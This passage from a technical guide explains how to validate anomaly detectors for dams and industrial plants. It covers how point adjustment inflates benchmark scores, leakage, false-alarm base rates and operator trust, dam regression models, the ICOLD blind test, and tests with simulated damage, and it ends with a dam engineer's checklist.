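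F1 is a poor guide because a false flag and a missed reading lower it equally, even though a false flag may waste an hour of a technician's time and a missed reading may lead to deaths downstream. F1 also ignores timing. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) gives the example of a weakening pump that spoils a batch every night for ten nights. A detector that notices only the first bad night can save ten batches, while one that notices only the last saves one, yet both find one anomaly in ten.

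*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a variant that includes timing by counting an event as detected only if an alarm comes within the event's first k readings. The owner can base k on how long people need to act. At the reservoir, with a reading every five minutes, k would be four or five. For slow wear it could be far larger, and the deadline may fall before the failure itself. In CISA's fictional generator maintenance example, the goal is to detect a failure 30 days ahead.

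The test plan should also say how long before an event an alarm can come and still count. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos tried ten measures on made-up cases, including one in which the alarm came before the labelled start of the anomaly. That case had an event-based F1 of zero, although a dam engineer might welcome such an alarm.

Recall also has to account for abstentions. If the detector shows "cannot judge" during an event, the fair choice is to count the event as missed and record separately whether the fallback caught it. If such events were left out, a developer could raise the detector's recall by making it abstain on every difficult case.

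### How point adjustment inflated the scores

Point adjustment is a step researchers apply before calculating precision and recall. If the detector flags any reading within an event, they count every reading in that event as correctly flagged. This is reasonable in that one alarm is enough to make an operator look, and the operator can then find the rest of the event. But one lucky flag can count as hundreds of correct ones, while each false flag still counts only once.

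Take data in which 12% of readings are anomalous, in events of 100 readings each, and a program that flags 5% of all readings at random. Before adjustment, its precision is 0.12, because 12% of whatever it flags is anomalous, and its recall is 0.05:

F1 = 2 × 0.12 × 0.05 / (0.12 + 0.05) = 0.07

The chance that it flags at least one of the 100 readings in an event is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.994. After adjustment, recall is therefore 0.994. Correct flags now make up 0.12 × 0.994 = 0.119 of all readings, while false flags still make up 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.044, so precision rises to 0.119/0.163 = 0.73:

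F1 = 2 × 0.73 × 0.994 / (0.73 + 0.994) = 0.84

The program flags readings at random, without using any data from the plant. With a reading every second, it would flag more than 4,000 readings a day. Its adjusted score also depends heavily on the length of the events. If they lasted 10 readings instead of 100, the same random flags would score about 0.45.

Kim and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, using SWaT and WADI, recordings from two water systems built for research. Random anomaly scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, as good as the results of the best published detectors. Without adjustment, the F1 values were 0.216 and 0.109.

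A program can get even those two low figures by flagging every reading as anomalous. Its recall is then 1 and its precision equals the share of anomalous readings, q, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q). This is 0.216 for SWaT, where q is 12.14%, and 0.109 for WADI, where q is 5.778%. An unadjusted F1 should be compared with this baseline, since 0.2 is worse than flagging everything on SWaT but would be respectable where one reading in a thousand is anomalous.

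The test data also had four problems, according to Wu and Keogh: anomalies that are too easy, far too many anomalies, wrong labels, and failures that always come near the end of a recording. To show how easy the anomalies were, they tried to find them with a single line of code. A typical line flags a reading if the jump from the previous reading exceeds the recent average jump by some margin. Lines like this solved 316 of the 367 series (86.1%) in a popular collection from Yahoo. Wu and Keogh used the labels to choose the constants that worked best on each series, so their result shows that the test was easy but is weak evidence of how well one line of code would do on new data.

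### What better measures show

Researchers have proposed many replacement measures. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) sorts more than twenty measures by purpose, such as rewarding early alarms or penalizing the time people spend on checks. It found that the measures differ by up to a factor of ten in how well they separate real detectors from random guessing.

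Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds in one number. It allows some tolerance at the edges of each event because labels are seldom exact to the second. On one of their made-up cases, a random score got 0.73 with point adjustment, 0.70 on Affiliation-F1, which gives credit for flags close to an event, and 0.09 on VUS-PR. They also show a detector that missed two anomalies but still had an AUROC of 0.97, because AUROC is easy to raise when nearly all readings are normal.

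Changing the measure can reverse which of two detectors scores better. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives results for random scores, an autoencoder and principal component analysis (PCA), a decades-old linear method that learns which readings normally rise and fall together.

| Detector | SWaT: F1 | SWaT: affiliation-F1 | SWaT: VUS-PR | WADI: F1 | WADI: VUS-PR |
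|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| PCA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Autoencoder | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Random scores beat PCA on SWaT when measured by affiliation-F1. On the other two measures, PCA is far ahead of random scores and also beats the autoencoder on both datasets.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random scores could rate well under the replacement measures. It compared them with the best of six real detectors on 250 recordings, and counted the recordings on which the random score reached at least 90% of the real detector's result. With a single random attempt, this happened on no more than 11% of recordings under any of the new measures. When Lyu kept only the best of 41 attempts, it happened on 98% of recordings under affiliation-F1, about 60% under measures based on AUROC, and 8% under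 VUS-PR. The ranking of measures was broadly similar on other data, though the figure for VUS-PR reached 25% on one collection. None of the data came from SWaT or WADI.

A vendor that trains 40 versions of a model and shows an owner the best result has done the same thing as Lyu's random program, perhaps without meaning to. The owner should ask how many versions the vendor tried and how the average one did.

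Better measures usually shrink the advantage of complicated models. Liu and Paparrizos ran 40 detectors on 1,070 recordings. On recordings from a single sensor, a form of PCA came first and more than half of the top 12 were statistical methods. Neural networks did better on recordings from many sensors, taking two of the top three places, but PCA also ranked near the top. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz and colleagues, 2024) found that PCA beat the deep models on unadjusted F1 for SWaT and WADI. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared PCA with a well-known deep model 100 times on each of 28 computer servers. PCA did about as well as the deep model, and could beat it without point adjustment.

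Neural networks sometimes do better than simpler methods. In the comparison above, a convolutional network had a higher F1 than PCA on SWaT (0.42 to 0.35), but a lower one on WADI. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) found that a light autoencoder and a simple linear forecaster were among the best methods on Liu and Paparrizos's benchmark and typically ran in about one second. It argues that earlier studies did not get the best performance from deep learning. *MSAD* (2025) reports that every large comparison has found that no method is best on all kinds of data. An owner should therefore ask for PCA or a classical regression in the same test, and pay for a more complicated model only if it catches more events in time with the same number of false alarms.

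In Liu and Paparrizos's tests, large ready-made models trained on huge collections of time series were good at finding single odd readings but struggled with long anomalies. This was mostly because they predict one step at a time from a short stretch of recent data. The weakness matters for dams because a slow leak is a long anomaly, and it soon fills the recent data the model uses to predict.

### The public industrial datasets

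Research on industrial plants often uses the same four datasets. iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, recorded SWaT and WADI. HAI combines real boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with simulated power generation, which makes it the closest of the four to a power station. The sizes below come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026).

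| Dataset | Plant | Variables | Normal data | Data with attacks | Anomalous readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment in six stages | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 12.1% |
| WADI | Water distribution in three stages | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 5.8% |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water treatment, with simulated generation | 86 | About 10 days | About 3 days, with 50 attack scenarios | 4.0% |

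The fourth dataset, BATADAL, comes from a competition and is entirely simulated. It has hourly values of 43 variables from the water network of an imaginary town, with a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The organisers based half of each entry's score on how soon it detected the attacks, a useful measure that most researchers leave out.

The anomalies in all four datasets are cyber-attacks, in which someone temporarily changes a reading or a command. None of the datasets includes examples of seeping foundations, ageing transformers or sagging lines. The three recorded at physical plants cover two or three weeks at most, so they can't be used to test how a detector trained in summer performs in winter.

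Attacks are also much too frequent in these datasets, which makes precision look far better than it would be in service. HAI has one about every 95 minutes on average. Suppose a detector flags 80% of anomalous readings and 1% of normal ones. Its precision is 0.92 when 12% of readings are anomalous, as in SWaT, but 0.07 at a plant where 0.1% are.

A single event can also dominate a score. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes an anomaly about 34,900 readings long that accounts for about 65% of the anomalous readings in its dataset. The numbers fit SWaT, which has about 54,600 anomalous readings. A detector that caught only this attack, which lasted nearly ten hours, would have a recall of more than 0.6.

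Two papers that report results on WADI may not have used the same data. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* lists 123 variables and about 785,000 training readings. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists 127 sensors and 118,800 training readings, apparently after keeping one reading in ten. Sarfraz and colleagues criticize this inconsistency in the choice of WADI sensors and also consider SWaT flawed.

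The limited evidence on whether results carry over to another plant is discouraging. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. The disturbances followed the same design in both places, and each detector could flag no more than 0.1% of normal readings. On the simulator, at the second of four levels of severity, the classical methods detected six of the seven disturbances perfectly, while neural networks scored 0.89 or better on two. At the real plant, detection rates fell by amounts that varied by detector and disturbance, and the neural networks did worst.

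Because the falls were uneven, an owner can't take a fifth off a published score to estimate performance at a real site. Blakely's comparison covers only two plants, both running steadily, so it can't show how large the fall would be at a dam or substation. It is still a better basis for a decision than a single score on SWaT, because it fixes the rate of false flags first. That limit is not especially strict, since 0.1% allows about 105 false flags a year from a detector that scores every five minutes.

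### Leakage and thresholds chosen with hindsight

Leakage means that information from the test data has reached the model during training. With sensor data, the usual cause is a random split. If a developer trains a model on a random 80% of readings and tests it on the rest, the training data may include the water levels at 10:00 and 10:10, and the test data the level at 10:05. The model will score very well, but the score will show only that it can estimate a reading from those just before and after it.

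To keep test data out of training, developers should split the data by date, training on the earlier years and testing on the later ones. If a detector uses the past 12 hours of readings, the two periods must also be at least 12 hours apart, or the first test windows will include training data. For a classifier, all the readings from one event must go on the same side of the split. Developers must calculate averages and scaling factors from the training period alone. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists leakage over time and the way researchers split their data as recurring problems in the field, and notes that such choices can change how detectors rank.

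The problem is harder with ready-made models, because their developers may have trained them on the public benchmarks. Liu and Paparrizos point out that the training data for one such model, MOMENT, included anomaly detection datasets. An owner can avoid this by testing on the plant's own unpublished records.

Choosing the threshold on the test data is a subtler kind of leakage. Many studies try every threshold and report results for the one with the highest F1. Kim and colleagues describe this practice, and Sarfraz and colleagues, who criticise many other practices in the field, acknowledge using it themselves. It does little harm when the aim is to compare methods, since all of them get the same help. But the resulting score is no use to a control room, where somebody has to set the threshold before the event happens.

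A fair test at a dam with ten years of records might train the model on the first six years, use the next two to set a threshold that gives no more false alarms than the owner can accept, and then run the detector once on the last two, with the model and threshold fixed. If the result is poor and the developer changes the model, those last two years have become development data, and the next fair test needs new data. In practice most teams use the test data more than once, and they should at least record how many times.

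### Why most alarms are false

A dam has 200 instruments, each read once a day, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations from the predicted value. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, a healthy instrument exceeds the threshold, in one direction or the other, on 0.27% of days:

false alarms per year = 200 × 365 × 0.0027 = 197

Now suppose one real event occurs each year and the detector catches it 90% of the time:

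share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (0.9 + 197) = 0.45%

So fewer than one alarm in 200 is real, even though the detector catches nine events in ten and is wrong about a healthy instrument less than three times in a thousand. The base rate, meaning the frequency of real events, is so low that even a tiny error rate on healthy readings produces far more false alarms than real ones. CISA's guidance tells operators to do this calculation by comparing false positives with the base rate of true positives.

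Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real events. At four standard deviations, false alarms drop to about five a year, and about 12% of alarms would be real. But an event that exceeds three standard deviations 90% of the time, with the same bell-curve errors, exceeds four only about 61% of the time, so the detector would miss about four in ten such events.

Where there is time, a simpler way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second day's reading. If an alarm requires the same instrument to exceed three standard deviations on two successive days, the formula predicts about one false alarm every two years. A real event that lasts a week would almost certainly still trigger the alarm, usually on the second day. A day's delay may not matter at a dam, but a grid event would be long over by then, so grid operators can apply the same rule to readings a second apart.

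The formula underestimates false alarms because real errors are not independent. A loose cable is still loose the next morning, and a heatwave unlike any in the model's training data lasts for days. If half of all false exceedances recur the next day, the two-day rule gives about 50 false alarms a year. Errors can also affect many instruments together, so a heatwave may set off 30 joint meters at once. Engineers should therefore count the false alarms in a year of real records and treat the bell-curve figure as a first guess.

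### Alarm load and trust

Control rooms have guidance on how many alarms a person can handle. Under EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that run industrial plants, a long-run average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable. IEC 62682, the international standard for managing alarms in the process industries, uses a similar figure. One alarm every 10 minutes is 144 a day, or more than 52,000 a year.

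Judging the detector's 197 false alarms a year by this standard is misleading, although a vendor could truthfully say that they are well within the guidance. The guidance is about workload, and it assumes that each alarm calls for a response, which is how IEC 62682 defines an alarm. The time this takes varies. An operator can deal with a pump trip in a minute, while an odd pressure under a dam may need a manual reading, a check of the neighbouring instruments and a walk through the gallery. At two hours each, 197 false alarms would take nearly 400 hours, or about ten working weeks of an engineer's year.

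EEMUA 191's guidance is more directly useful for bursts of alarms. It recommends no more than 10 in the 10 minutes after a major upset. If a storm sets off 30 joint meters together, the detector should raise one alarm that lists all 30.

The loss of trust that false alarms cause is a bigger worry than the workload. In a laboratory experiment published by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in 1995, students worked on a task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most students answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. The students had nothing at stake, and an engineer responsible for a dam would probably be more careful. However, Enbridge's control room staff had a great deal at stake and still explained away correct leak alarms on Line 6B.

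People's responses therefore belong in the calculation:

share of events acted on = share detected in time × share of alarms people act on

If a detector catches 90% of events but raises so many false alarms that staff act on only half of its alarms, it protects against 45% of events. A detector that catches only 75% of events protects against more of them if staff act on every alarm, but a developer who compared only recall would choose the first. Nobody knows in advance what share of alarms staff will act on, but an owner can estimate it by sending test alarms without notice on ordinary shifts and recording how many lead to a proper check.

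A detector that rarely raises an alarm carries the opposite risk, that people will rely on it too much. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on AI may overlook safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run the plant without it. For this reason, a drop in false alarms does not justify fewer inspections.

Some flags can be reviewed later instead of setting off an alarm. One requirement in CISA's generator example is that erroneous alarms are rare and come with enough context to act on. The dam owner could keep the limit of three standard deviations for a list that an engineer reviews every Monday, since four doubtful readings a week are easy to check. The alarm would then sound only when a reading passes four standard deviations or when several neighbouring instruments move together. The weekly list would catch many of the slow events that the stricter alarm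 misses, provided they take longer than a week to become dangerous.

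## Validating a detector for a dam

Researchers have extensively tested the predictions that dam detectors rely on, using healthy dams, mainly concrete arch dams. They have much less evidence on whether the detectors would pick up damage, because the records contain almost no examples of it.

### The standard regression model

Dam engineers have used the same basic formula since the 1960s. The hydrostatic-season-time (HST) model predicts a displacement, such as that of a pendulum at the crest, from the water level, the season and the passage of time:

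predicted displacement = a₀ + (a₁h + a₂h² + a₃h³ + a₄h⁴) + (b₁ sin d + b₂ cos d) + ct

Here h is the height of the water above the base, d is the day of the year expressed as an angle (2π × day/365), and t is the time in years since the record began. Engineers choose the constants a, b and c by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals.

The powers of h describe how a rising reservoir pushes the dam downstream, with each extra metre of water moving it further than the last. The sine and cosine stand in for temperature, since an arch dam moves downstream when its concrete cools and shrinks, and upstream when it warms. The last term covers any lasting movement that water level and season don't explain, such as slow creep of the concrete under load.

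Mata, Salazar and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Machine Learning Models for Structural Dam Behaviour Interpretation and Prediction*, fitted a short version to Salamonde, a 75-metre arch dam in Portugal. They needed only h⁴ and the seasonal terms, because they found no relevant trend over time. Raising the water from the bottom to the top of their scale moves the measured point 26.4 millimetres downstream. Their seasonal constants imply a further swing of about 18 millimetres over the year, with the dam furthest downstream in mid-February.

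The alarm threshold is again a multiple of the residuals' standard deviation, which engineers should measure in healthy years they did not use for fitting. In the examples below, the standard deviation is 0.8 millimetres and the multiplier is 3, so the threshold is 2.4 millimetres.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

A regression tree sorts past readings into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the water was above 230 metres, and predicts the average of the group. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network combines the inputs through many smooth curves. Boosted trees and neural networks can both capture effects that the HST formula leaves out, such as a seasonal movement that depends on how full the reservoir is. However, they can also overfit, meaning that they reproduce chance patterns in the training data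 and then do worse on new readings.

Mata's group checked for this at Salamonde by training models on data from 2000 to 2014 and testing them on data from 2015 to 2019. In the training years, boosted trees, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine were all more accurate than the regression. In the test years, all four were less accurate than before, and the regression was slightly ahead. This shows why accuracy in the training years is no basis for choosing a model. The researchers had not tuned the models for the best possible accuracy, so regression may not be better in general.

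The test was also easy, because the reservoir stayed high throughout and most of the training data came from periods of high water. When the researchers plotted predicted displacement against water level for each month, some curves had flat stretches and sudden bends at low levels, which doesn't match how an arch dam behaves. A dam engineer can make the same plot in an afternoon and reject a model whose curves make no physical sense.

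Nogara and Bolzon found that no method was consistently best across the published comparisons, and concluded that the choice of inputs and training period often matters more than the method. Networks that process readings as a sequence usually do better than other learned models. In one study of uplift pressure, these networks cut the average error from more than 0.8 metres of water to between 0.15 and 0.23 metres.

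Some of the inputs behind this accuracy may make anomalies harder to detect. In another study in the review, a network's error was 0.30 millimetres when its inputs included displacements at related points on the dam, and at least 0.77 millimetres when researchers removed part of that information. But if a whole block slides, the neighbouring points move too, and the model may predict the slide as normal behaviour. A model that uses the pendulum's own recent readings may also predict slow movements as normal. For safety monitoring, a less accurate model that uses only water level and temperature may be better.

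### When the water passes its record

Suppose a flood lifts the reservoir 3 metres above the highest level in the training data, and the healthy dam moves 0.9 millimetres for each extra metre. The prediction of a tree model stops rising at the record, because every higher level falls into the same top group:

residual = 3 m × 0.9 mm per m = 2.7 mm

This exceeds the limit of 2.4 millimetres, so the detector raises a false alarm during a record flood. The HST formula would have extended its curve and left a residual near zero, provided the dam still followed that curve.

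A drought can cause the detector to miss damage. If the water is 3 metres below its record low and the dam is just as sensitive there, a healthy dam stands 2.7 millimetres upstream of the tree model's prediction, which again triggers a false alarm. If damage then pushes the dam 3 millimetres downstream, the residual shrinks to 0.3 millimetres and the alarm stops.

Mata's group advises against using any of these models, including the regression, outside the range of its training data. The detector should therefore show "cannot judge" when the water level is above the highest or below the lowest level in that data. Engineers can prepare for this by calculating the expected displacements at such levels with a structural model and keeping the results in the control room.

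### Eighteen teams and one dam

The most informative public comparison is a blind test held in 2022 for the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), with results published in Klun, Kryžanowski and Humar (2024), *16th International Benchmark Workshop on Numerical Analysis of Dams*. Eighteen teams received readings from 2000 to 2012 for a 45-metre arch dam that EDF owns in southern France, along with water levels and temperatures up to 2017, but not the dam's response after 2012. They had to predict that response for the first half of 2013 and then for July 2013 to December 2017, and set an upper and lower alarm limit for each reading.

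For the crest pendulum, the median of the teams' average errors in the first half of 2013 was close to 2 millimetres, about a tenth of the dam's movement in that period. Four entries, using several different methods, had errors below 1.2 millimetres. Models based only on structural calculation had errors of 3.3 to 3.8 millimetres. The later period was harder to predict, partly because the reservoir fell unusually low in early 2016. The table gives the crest pendulum results for five entries.

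| Method | Average error, early 2013 | Average error, 2013–2017 | Alarm limit | Normal readings inside limits, early 2013 | Normal readings inside limits, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with boosted trees | 1.05 mm | 2.93 mm | 2 standard deviations | 89% | 66% |
| Regression with custom formulas | 1.15 mm | 2.06 mm | 99th percentile of past errors | 100% | 96% |
| Boosted trees | 1.15 mm | 2.15 mm | Largest past errors | 100% | 93% |
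| HST with temperature | 1.50 mm | 6.01 mm | 2 standard deviations | 100% | 79% |
| Regression with structural model | 2.29 mm | 2.19 mm | 3 standard deviations | 100% | 100% |

A third of normal readings later fell outside the limits of the entry that was most accurate in early 2013. Only the entry in the last row kept more than 95% of readings inside its limits for every instrument in both periods, largely because its limits were wide. Its predictions were less accurate than those of many other entries. On the crest pendulum, the entries that exceeded 95% in the later period had limits spanning roughly 30% to 50% of the dam's full range of movement. If the prediction lies midway between the limits, an abnormal shift of 15% to 25% of that range could occur without triggering an alarm.

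The perfect scores for early 2013 are also weak evidence, because the test had only about 18 readings per instrument, one every week and a half. A perfect score on 18 readings is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 15%.

According to EDF, nothing abnormal happened at the dam between 2013 and 2017, so the exercise measured false alarms but could not measure missed events. The label "normal" is slightly uncertain, because after October 2016 the four best models of foundation movement all began to predict more movement than the pendulum recorded, which the organisers thought might indicate a change in the dam.

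### Wider limits where data are sparse

A fixed warning limit works poorly if a model's errors grow in unfamiliar conditions. *Adaptive Warning Thresholds for Dam Safety* (Silva-Cancino, Salazar and colleagues, 2025) widens the limit when past readings include few examples of the current water level and temperature. The method places a bell-shaped curve at each past combination of water level and temperature, then adds the curves to get a density. Where the density is high, the limit is 2 standard deviations. It rises to 3 at a density of 0.5, to 6 at 0.2, and further below that.

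The researchers tested the method with boosted trees on a 102-metre arch dam. They trained the trees on data from 1991 to 1997 and tested them on data from 1998 and 1999, when the reservoir often fell below its earlier range. A fixed limit of 3 standard deviations flagged between 31% and 59% of healthy readings on the four pendulums. The adaptive limit flagged 1.2% on three of them and 11.1% on the fourth. When the researchers extended the training data to 1999 and tested on 2000 and 2001, the fixed limit flagged 6% to 27% and the adaptive limit at most 1.2%.

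Part of this improvement comes from comparing the adaptive method with a poorly set fixed limit. The fixed limit was based on the standard deviation of the training residuals, which boosted trees make very small. On one pendulum, that standard deviation was 0.53 millimetres in training and 1.75 in the first test, so the fixed limit of 1.6 millimetres was smaller than the model's ordinary error on new data. An owner should first recalculate the fixed limit from years that the model has not seen, then check how much the adaptive method adds.

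The data in this study, like those in the ICOLD exercise, included no damage, so they could not show how many events a wider limit would miss. At 6 standard deviations, the limit on that pendulum is 3.2 millimetres, so the screen would still show "normal" for a 3-millimetre shift. If the smallest movement that matters to the dam's safety is 2.5 millimetres, the detector should show "cannot judge" whenever its limit exceeds that.

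### Limits that bad readings have stretched

Faulty readings in the training data can make a limit far too wide. Suppose 95% of residuals have the usual standard deviation of 0.8 millimetres, but a loose cable has added 10 millimetres to the other 5%. The standard deviation of the whole set is 2.3 millimetres, and the limit of 3 standard deviations grows from 2.4 to 7.0 millimetres.

In *Enhanced Early Warning Threshold Setting for Dam Safety Monitoring Based on M-Estimation*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) reduce this effect by giving past readings less weight the further they are from the rest, and no weight to extreme values. They also add an allowance for the prediction's uncertainty. In their sensitivity tests, the method remained robust until about 20% of readings were outliers.

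They compared the new method with the ordinary rule of 3 standard deviations on 94,241 readings taken at 259 points on two Chinese dams from 2014 to 2018. Specialists had picked out 1,580 abnormal seepage readings by hand. The ordinary rule missed 1,316 of these, and the new method missed 94. The paper reports inconsistent overall error rates, but these counts are consistent with one another. An overall rate can also mislead, because the ordinary rule had an error rate of only 2.48% across all seepage readings while missing 83% of the abnormal ones.

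The labels mark readings that looked odd to a specialist, many of them jumps or erratic swings. The study is therefore good evidence about cleaning data and setting limits, but it doesn't show that either rule would detect a failing dam.

### The movement that retraining hides

Suppose one block of a dam slides downstream by 1 millimetre a year. Engineers refit the model every January so its predictions match the dam's position at that time. The table compares this model with one they fitted only once, before the slide began. The limit is again 2.4 millimetres.

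| End of year | Total movement | Residual, model refitted yearly | Residual, unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 2 | 2 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm |
| 3 | 3 mm | 1 mm | 3 mm, alarm |
| 10 | 10 mm | 1 mm | 10 mm, alarm |

The slide alone never pushes the refitted model's residual to the limit, even after 10 millimetres of movement. Ordinary scatter would push an occasional reading over the limit, but the next reading would usually be back within it, and staff would probably blame the instrument. The unchanged model's residual reaches the limit after about 29 months.

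The time term in the HST formula can hide the same slide. If engineers fit the formula to data that include the movement, c becomes 1 millimetre a year and the residuals stay near zero. They should therefore monitor c itself and investigate when it changes. At Salamonde, Mata's group left out the time term and fitted a straight line to the residuals. The line sloped slightly upstream but explained less than 10% of the variation, too little to support a conclusion.

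Never refitting the model isn't practical either, because it gradually produces more false alarms as concrete ages and owners replace instruments. Mata's group recommends regular updates, but only with data that represent acceptable behaviour. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the past year's behaviour was acceptable before updating the model with that year's data. The simplest safeguard is to keep the original model running beside the updated one and set a limit on total movement since the original fit.

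### Tests with simulated damage

To measure missed events, researchers simulate damage on a computer. In *Anomaly Detection in Dam Behaviour with Machine Learning Classification Models*, Salazar, Conde and colleagues (2021) used a finite element model, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. They modelled an 81-metre Spanish arch dam with its actual water levels and air temperatures from March 1999 to March 2004. For the intact dam and seven cracked versions, they calculated daily displacements at 28 points and added a little random noise. They trained the detectors on the first three years, tested them on the fourth and used the fifth for a final check.

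A classifier trained on all seven cracks classified almost every case correctly. The researchers then removed three of the cracks from the training data, which is closer to real use, since nobody knows in advance where a dam will crack. A random forest detected the three omitted cracks in 52%, 67% and 90% of cases and classified the rest as normal. A different detector, trained only on data from the intact dam, detected 86% of cracked cases and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy ones.

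With daily readings, a 5% false alarm rate means about 18 false alarms a year. The researchers reduced these by accepting a result only when two in a row agreed and treating the others as uncertain. In the final year, 0.1% of cases were confirmed false alarms and 3.8% were confirmed misses.

One crack, at the downstream foot of the dam, hardly changed the displacements because the weight of water kept it closed most of the time. Simulation is valuable for finding such blind spots before an owner buys a detector. It is much less reliable for estimating how often a detector would catch a real failure, for several reasons:

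- It covers only the damage that engineers thought of. A weak seam in the rock that nobody has found will not be in the model.
- These cracks had their full size from the first day. A real crack may grow over years, slowly enough for retraining to absorb it.
- The simulated instruments had small random errors, but no drift, broken cables or missing weeks.
- A simulated dam differs from the real one. In the ICOLD test, purely structural models were wrong by more than 3 millimetres on average in early 2013, and a crack may move the crest by less than that.

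Engineers can deal with some of these problems by simulating only the effect of the damage. They calculate the difference between simulated readings from the cracked and intact dam and add it to real readings, so the test keeps the real noise, gaps and prediction errors. They can also let the difference grow slowly and repeat the test at several sizes. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 millimetres and the limit is 2.4 millimetres, a lasting shift of 2.4 millimetres pushes only half of the readings over the limit. A shift of about 3.4 millimetres is needed to push nine in ten over it.

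The result is a statement such as "the detector finds a 3.4-millimetre shift of the central block within two readings 99% of the time, if the errors are independent". An engineer can compare that shift with the movement that would endanger the dam. The statement does not give a probability of failure on demand, because nobody knows how often real failures would resemble the simulated ones.

### Embankment and tailings dams

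Displacement is often a poor early sign of trouble in an embankment dam because internal erosion can advance while the surface barely moves. Seepage flow and pore pressure (the pressure of water between soil grains) matter more. Nogara and Bolzon note that research covers these measurements less extensively than displacement, and that the results tend to be specific to one dam.

The ICOLD exercise shows how hard seepage is to predict, even at a well-instrumented concrete dam. Every team that tried to predict it underestimated the flow in the first two months of 2013, and no model reproduced the highest flows in the following years. Two models had fairly low average errors, but the organisers judged them useless for finding anomalies because they missed most of the high flows. Some important cause was missing from the inputs. The nearest rain gauge was 5 kilometres away, and one team suspected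 that rain was running into the measuring weir.

Maintenance also makes readings harder to interpret. One piezometer at the French dam had a leaking pipe in 2008, and workers cleaned the drains that September. The piezometer's behaviour changed again in 2012, and the owner's safety report did not establish whether the sensor was at fault or the benefit of the cleaning had worn off. A detector for an embankment dam therefore needs a maintenance log in its records, and engineers should recheck its predictions after any work on the drains.

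The HST formula also needs changes before it can predict pore pressure. Water may take weeks to seep through a clay core, so the average reservoir level over the past month can be a better input than today's level. Alarms should combine readings from several instruments, because a lower flow at the weir doesn't always mean the dam is safer. If a drain blocks, less water reaches the weir while the pressure inside the dam rises. Flow alone doesn't reveal erosion either, so someone has to check whether the water is cloudy or carries sediment.

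Validation is even harder for tailings dams, because many owners keep raising them as the mine produces waste. Each new layer adds load and can take the dam outside the range for which the detector was validated, so last year's readings may be a poor guide to what is normal now. The main pore pressure limits should come from a stability calculation, repeated for each new height, and the learned detector can supplement those limits but not replace them. Readings were steady before the Brumadinho collapse, which shows that neither the limits nor the detector can substitute for investigating how much strength the material has in reserve.

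### Failures that no instrument measures

Instruments cover only a small part of any dam. The pendulums in the ICOLD exercise measured the central block, and a detector that used only their readings could miss damage near the valley sides. Other failures begin outside the monitored structure, for example when driftwood blocks a spillway, a gate motor burns out or a landslide falls into the reservoir. A detector can pass every test on its instrument data and still not protect against any of these failures.

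Cameras can fill part of the gap, but they need their own validation. Nogara and Bolzon describe a network that searched drone photographs of one dam for cracks, with precision and recall of about 80%. In a later study that prepared the same photographs differently, recall was only 37%. At another dam, a system trained on pictures of cracks in roads and other concrete had an average precision of 25%, which rose to 54% after researchers added artificial images of that dam's surface. An owner should test such a system on cracks in the dam where it will be used, and keep sending inspectors to places a drone can't photograph.

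### Checklist for a dam engineer

- **Failure modes:** For each way the dam could fail, name the instrument that would respond, the expected change and the warning time. Assign an inspection to every failure mode without an instrument.
- **Comparison:** Fit the HST model to the same data. Use a learned model only if it does better in later years that neither model has seen.
- **Range:** Include the driest and fullest years in the tests. Write down the highest and lowest water levels in the training data, and confirm that the detector shows "cannot judge" beyond them.
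- **Physical sense:** Plot the predicted reading against water level for each month, and ask for an explanation of any flat stretch or sudden bend.
- **Inputs:** Shift a whole block of instruments together in a test, to check that the model doesn't use one moving point to excuse another.
- **Limits:** Calculate them from unseen healthy years, after dealing with faulty readings. Compare each limit with the smallest movement or pressure change that matters for safety.
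- **False alarms:** Count them for each instrument over at least one full year, with separate figures for high and low water.
- **Missed events:** Add simulated damage of several sizes and speeds to real readings. Record the smallest change that the detector finds in time.
- **Retraining:** Keep the original model running, set a limit on total movement, and require a dam engineer's signature before each update.
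- **Changes at the dam:** Repeat the relevant tests after drain cleaning, a new instrument, a repair or any increase in the dam's height.

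## Validating a detector for a power grid

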